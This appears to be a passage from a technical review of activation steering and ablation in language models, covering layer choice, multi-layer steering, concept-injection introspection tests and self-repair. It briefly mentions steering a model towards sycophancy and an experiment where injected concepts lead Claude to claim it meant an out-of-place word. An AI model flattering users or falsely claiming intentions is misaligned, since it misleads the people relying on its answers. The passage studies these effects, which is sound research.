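| Happiness | 3 | 23 | 29 | 19 |
| Sadness | 0 | 10 | 15 | 17 |
| Fear | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

A researcher who tested steering only at strength 1 would conclude that happiness has a very narrow location and that sadness has none. At strength 20, steering toward happiness works at a third of the layers. At strength 80, it works at fewer, perhaps because steering that strongly starts to damage the model's computation.

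### Contrastive activation addition

Many of these experiments use contrastive activation addition. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) tested it on seven behaviours in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They appended to multiple-choice questions either the answer that shows a behaviour or the one that shows its opposite. The steering vector for a layer is the average difference between that layer's activations at the two answer letters. While the model wrote its response, they added a multiple of this vector at every token after the user's prompt.

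To choose a layer, researchers tried steering at each one, subtracting or adding a concept's vector (multipliers of −1 and +1). The effect was largest around layer 13 of 32 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, and usually at layer 14 or 15 of 40 in the 13-billion-parameter version. At layer 13 of the larger model, subtracting the vector for short-sighted choices lowered the average probability of such answers from 0.49 to 0.44, and adding it raised the probability to 0.66. But adding the vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) lowered the average probability of sycophantic answers from 0.63 to 0.60 instead of raising it.

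All seven behaviours peaked at similar layers, which is a little odd if each concept has its own depth. In every case the model expressed the behaviour by choosing "A" or "B", so the peak may have more to do with how Llama 2 answers multiple-choice questions than with the behaviours themselves. The sweep also didn't hold steering strength constant, since a multiplier of 1 changes the activations by a different amount at each layer.

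### One layer, several layers or a choice for each input

*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* did control the steering strength, by making each steering vector 12% as long as the residual stream vector. The table shows the results of steering Qwen2.5-Omni-7B towards joy on 30 neutral prompts. A separate classifier estimated the probability that the resulting text expressed joy.

| Layers steered | Change in probability of joy (95% interval) | Random direction |
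|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | +0.55 (0.39 to 0.69) | −0.10 |
| 18 | +0.15 (−0.004 to 0.31) | −0.07 |
| 27, chosen by probing | +0.02 (−0.08 to 0.13) | +0.02 |

The paper's main claim is that steering the right four layers works about 26 times better than steering the one layer where a probe works best. Between single layers, the ratio is only about seven, and the interval for layer 18 just includes zero. The experiment gives good reason to avoid layer 27, but it can't show how much of the four layers' advantage comes from their depth rather than from steering more layers.

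The best steering layer was between 48% and 74% of depth in all three models the paper tested, while the best probing layer ranged from 29% to 100%. The paper calls the steering band "an architectural invariant". That seems premature, because Panickssery and colleagues found the best steering layers at 35–41% of depth. The two studies used different concepts, models and doses, so we can't tell which of these shifted the best layer.

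The best layer also varies from one input to the next. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Where to Steer*, applied contrastive activation addition to 13 sets of 1,000 questions. They measured steerability as the slope of a line relating the model's preference for the target answer to the steering multiplier. Choosing the best layer for each question in hindsight increased average steerability by 55% in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 86% in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, compared with using one fixed layer per behaviour. On average, the best layer was 3.8 layers from the fixed one in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen.

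Nobody can choose the best layer in hindsight when the model is in use, so Gadgil and colleagues trained a small network to predict it from the question. This raised steerability by 19% in Llama and 12% in Qwen, but missed most of the gain from choosing in hindsight. They also used the same multipliers at every layer, so a question's "best layer" may partly be the one where those multipliers happened to give the most suitable steering strength.

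In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) steered two 8-billion-parameter models on yes-or-no questions about six personality traits, testing all 4,960 possible sets of three layers. They also used the correct answers to pick, for each question, the three layers with the largest individual effects. This beat the best fixed set in 18 of 24 comparisons.

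A version that could run without the correct answers did less well, and a much simpler method usually matched it. The simpler method uses two fixed sets of layers, one for questions where "yes" expresses the trait and one for questions where "no" does, and a classifier chooses between them. In 20 of 24 comparisons, this method did at least as well as choosing layers for each question, though finding the two sets took 155 times as much computation. Much of the practical benefit of choosing layers for each input therefore seems to come from predicting which answer to push towards.

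Nelwan and Wicaksono also offer an explanation for why the exact layers matter so little. The effective layers lie in a middle band, where the steering vectors of different layers have an average cosine similarity of 0.65 in Llama and 0.61 in Aya, the other model. They call these vectors nearly collinear, which overstates the similarity, since these values correspond to an angle of about 50 degrees. But the vectors are similar enough for layers to substitute for one another. For the same reason, a question's best layer in *Where to Steer* can be several layers away from the fixed one without being much better than its neighbours.

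Steering more layers can work better for two reasons. *CircuitSteer* (2026) argues that pushing at successive layers stops later ones from compensating for the first push. The total push also grows, since three identical vectors at full strength add up to three times the push of one. Nelwan and Wicaksono therefore also tested dividing each push by the square root of the number of layers, which reduces the total for three layers to 3/√3, or about 1.7 times the push of one. At full strength, steering one fixed layer in Llama raised the probability of answers showing one trait from 81.7% to 89.2%, while steering three lowered it to 73.6%. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) steered three layers of an 80-layer model between anger and joy, and reports that steering a large fraction of the layers always made the output incoherent.

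### Injecting a concept and asking about it

Depth also matters when researchers steer a model and ask whether it can detect the change. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested this on Anthropic's Claude models. To get a vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations on "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into it and asked whether it detected one. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model coherently reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and identified it correctly.

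Claude Opus 4.1 correctly reported an injected thought in about 20% of trials when the injection was at the best layer, roughly two thirds of the way through the model. It never reported one in 100 trials without an injection. When the injection was at a later layer, the model sometimes mentioned the injected word without reporting anything unusual.

Lindsey does not treat this as evidence that concepts are located two thirds of the way through Opus 4.1. Each vector came from the layer it was added to, so the result depends both on how that layer represents the concept and on what later layers do with it.

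A second experiment shows that the best layer depends on the task. Lindsey wrote an out-of-place word into Opus 4.1's previous answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident, but injecting the matching concept earlier in the conversation made it more likely to claim that it had meant the word. Injection worked best slightly past the middle of the network, and the layer that had worked best in the first experiment was ineffective. This suggests that the best layer doesn't simply mark where the concept is located, because it changed with the question.

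*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) looked for the mechanism by which Gemma3-27B, which has 62 layers, detects injected concepts. Across 500 concepts, the model detected injections in the middle layers most often, but its ability to name the concept kept rising towards the late layers. Naming is easier there because a "bread" vector near the output directly makes the word "bread" more likely.

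To find which later layers detect the injection, the researchers replaced each MLP block's output with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing layer 45's output reduced detection the most, whether they had injected the concept at layer 29 or 37. With injection at layer 37, the detection rate fell from 39.0% to 24.2%. Copying layer 45's MLP output from an injected run into an ordinary run also made the model report an injection more often.

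That is much better evidence of location than the injection sweep, because layer 45 remained the most important layer when the injection moved. Injection worked best overall at layer 37, eight layers before the most important one. The mechanism also extends beyond layer 45, since detection fell by only about two fifths. The paper describes many features just after the injection that each respond to certain unusual activations. Together, they suppress "gate" features in layers 45 to 61 that otherwise favour answering "no".

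Before post-training (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant), Gemma reported injected thoughts about as often without an injection as with one. It must already have had some representation of bread, so the ability to detect an injection is separate from having the concept.

### How later layers hide an ablation

Removing something is harder to interpret than adding it, because later layers may make up for the loss, an effect researchers call self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured it in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and 1,209 factual prompts. They first calculated each layer's direct effect, which is how much its output directly adds to the score of the model's top answer. Then they replaced that output with the same layer's output from another prompt and measured how far the score fell.

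The fall in the top answer's score was usually smaller than the direct effect, although it should be at least as large because an ablation can also disrupt later layers. In one example, ablating the attention block in layer 18 made the one in layer 20 contribute much more. Some late MLP blocks, which normally lower the top answer's score, lowered it less after the ablation. At middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the loss.

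If a layer adds 3 points to the score and later layers make up 70% of that when it is ablated, the score falls by only 0.9 points. A researcher who relied on the ablation alone would underestimate the layer's contribution by a factor of more than three. Ablating several layers one at a time wouldn't necessarily reveal the mistake, because the others could compensate each time.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this to single attention heads and ordinary text, in several families of models. They define

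self-repair = change in the answer's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Self-repair appeared in many later layers, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

Part of the effect is simply normalisation. Removing a head's output usually makes the residual stream shorter, so the final normalisation scales everything else up. If S and S′ are the scaling factors before and after the ablation, and no other component changes, then

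change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original score is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the score by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. Normalisation has offset more than half of the 0.5 loss, even though the later layers' outputs are unchanged. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as rough.

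They thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose one. In their account, the compensating components are "counterweights" that already oppose the ablated component in the intact model. They studied how four models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for over half of the total effect. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in those neurons and measured what later components contributed to the answer:

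contribution = a + γλ

The signal strength λ is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. The constants a and γ belong to the later component. If a is 0.5 and γ is −1.5, the component contributes −1 normally and +0.5 once the signal is gone. It responds to the signal in the same way throughout, though a researcher who looked only at these two points might think a backup had switched on.

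Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at strengths in between fairly well. This is good evidence against a sudden switch in this task. However, the proportions may not hold elsewhere, because Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose output favours or suppresses words for true and false. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked.

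The paper's title refers to a problem that ablation shares with steering. Setting a neuron to zero or to its average may leave some of its signal about truth in place, or even reverse it, depending on the neuron's usual values. Using the same kind of ablation at every layer may therefore change the signal by different amounts.

Other work still finds backups that seem to do nothing until they are needed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) points out that ablating components one at a time in an intact model can't distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Its method removes the main components first, then looks for others whose ablation now does more harm. Under either explanation, a small effect from one ablation is poor evidence that a layer is unimportant.

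### When a removed concept comes back

Self-repair studies mostly measure the scores of answers, and McGrath and colleagues leave open whether later layers also replace the missing features. But redundancy can bring a concept back even without compensation.

Suppose layers 8 to 17 of a model each add 0.3 along a direction that represents the sentiment of a film review, for a total of 3. A researcher sets that direction to zero after layer 12, which removes the 1.5 added so far. If layers 13 to 17 compute sentiment from the text independently, they still add their 1.5, so the signal is back to half its usual size by layer 17. If those layers only copy sentiment from layer 12's output, the signal stays at zero.

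Editing at layer 17 removes the whole signal from that direction, but earlier layers may already have used the sentiment to set a sympathetic tone for the reply, and that tone may lie along a different direction. The review's earlier tokens can also carry sentiment, so attention can copy it back in the next layer if it is removed only at the final token.

BERT's later layers could largely restore part-of-speech information that researchers had removed from an early layer. How much later layers restore probably depends on the model, since the choice of layer made more difference in Henry's ablations of Qwen and Gemma than in those of older models.

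A failed probe at the edited layer is weak evidence that sentiment is gone, because the ablation was designed to make the probe fail. To check, the researcher would have to train new probes at each later layer and at other tokens, and test whether the model's replies still differ between positive and negative reviews. As with unlearning, the researcher should also try to recover what was removed. If the replies still differ, another round of ablations with the first one left in place can show which components now carry the sentiment.
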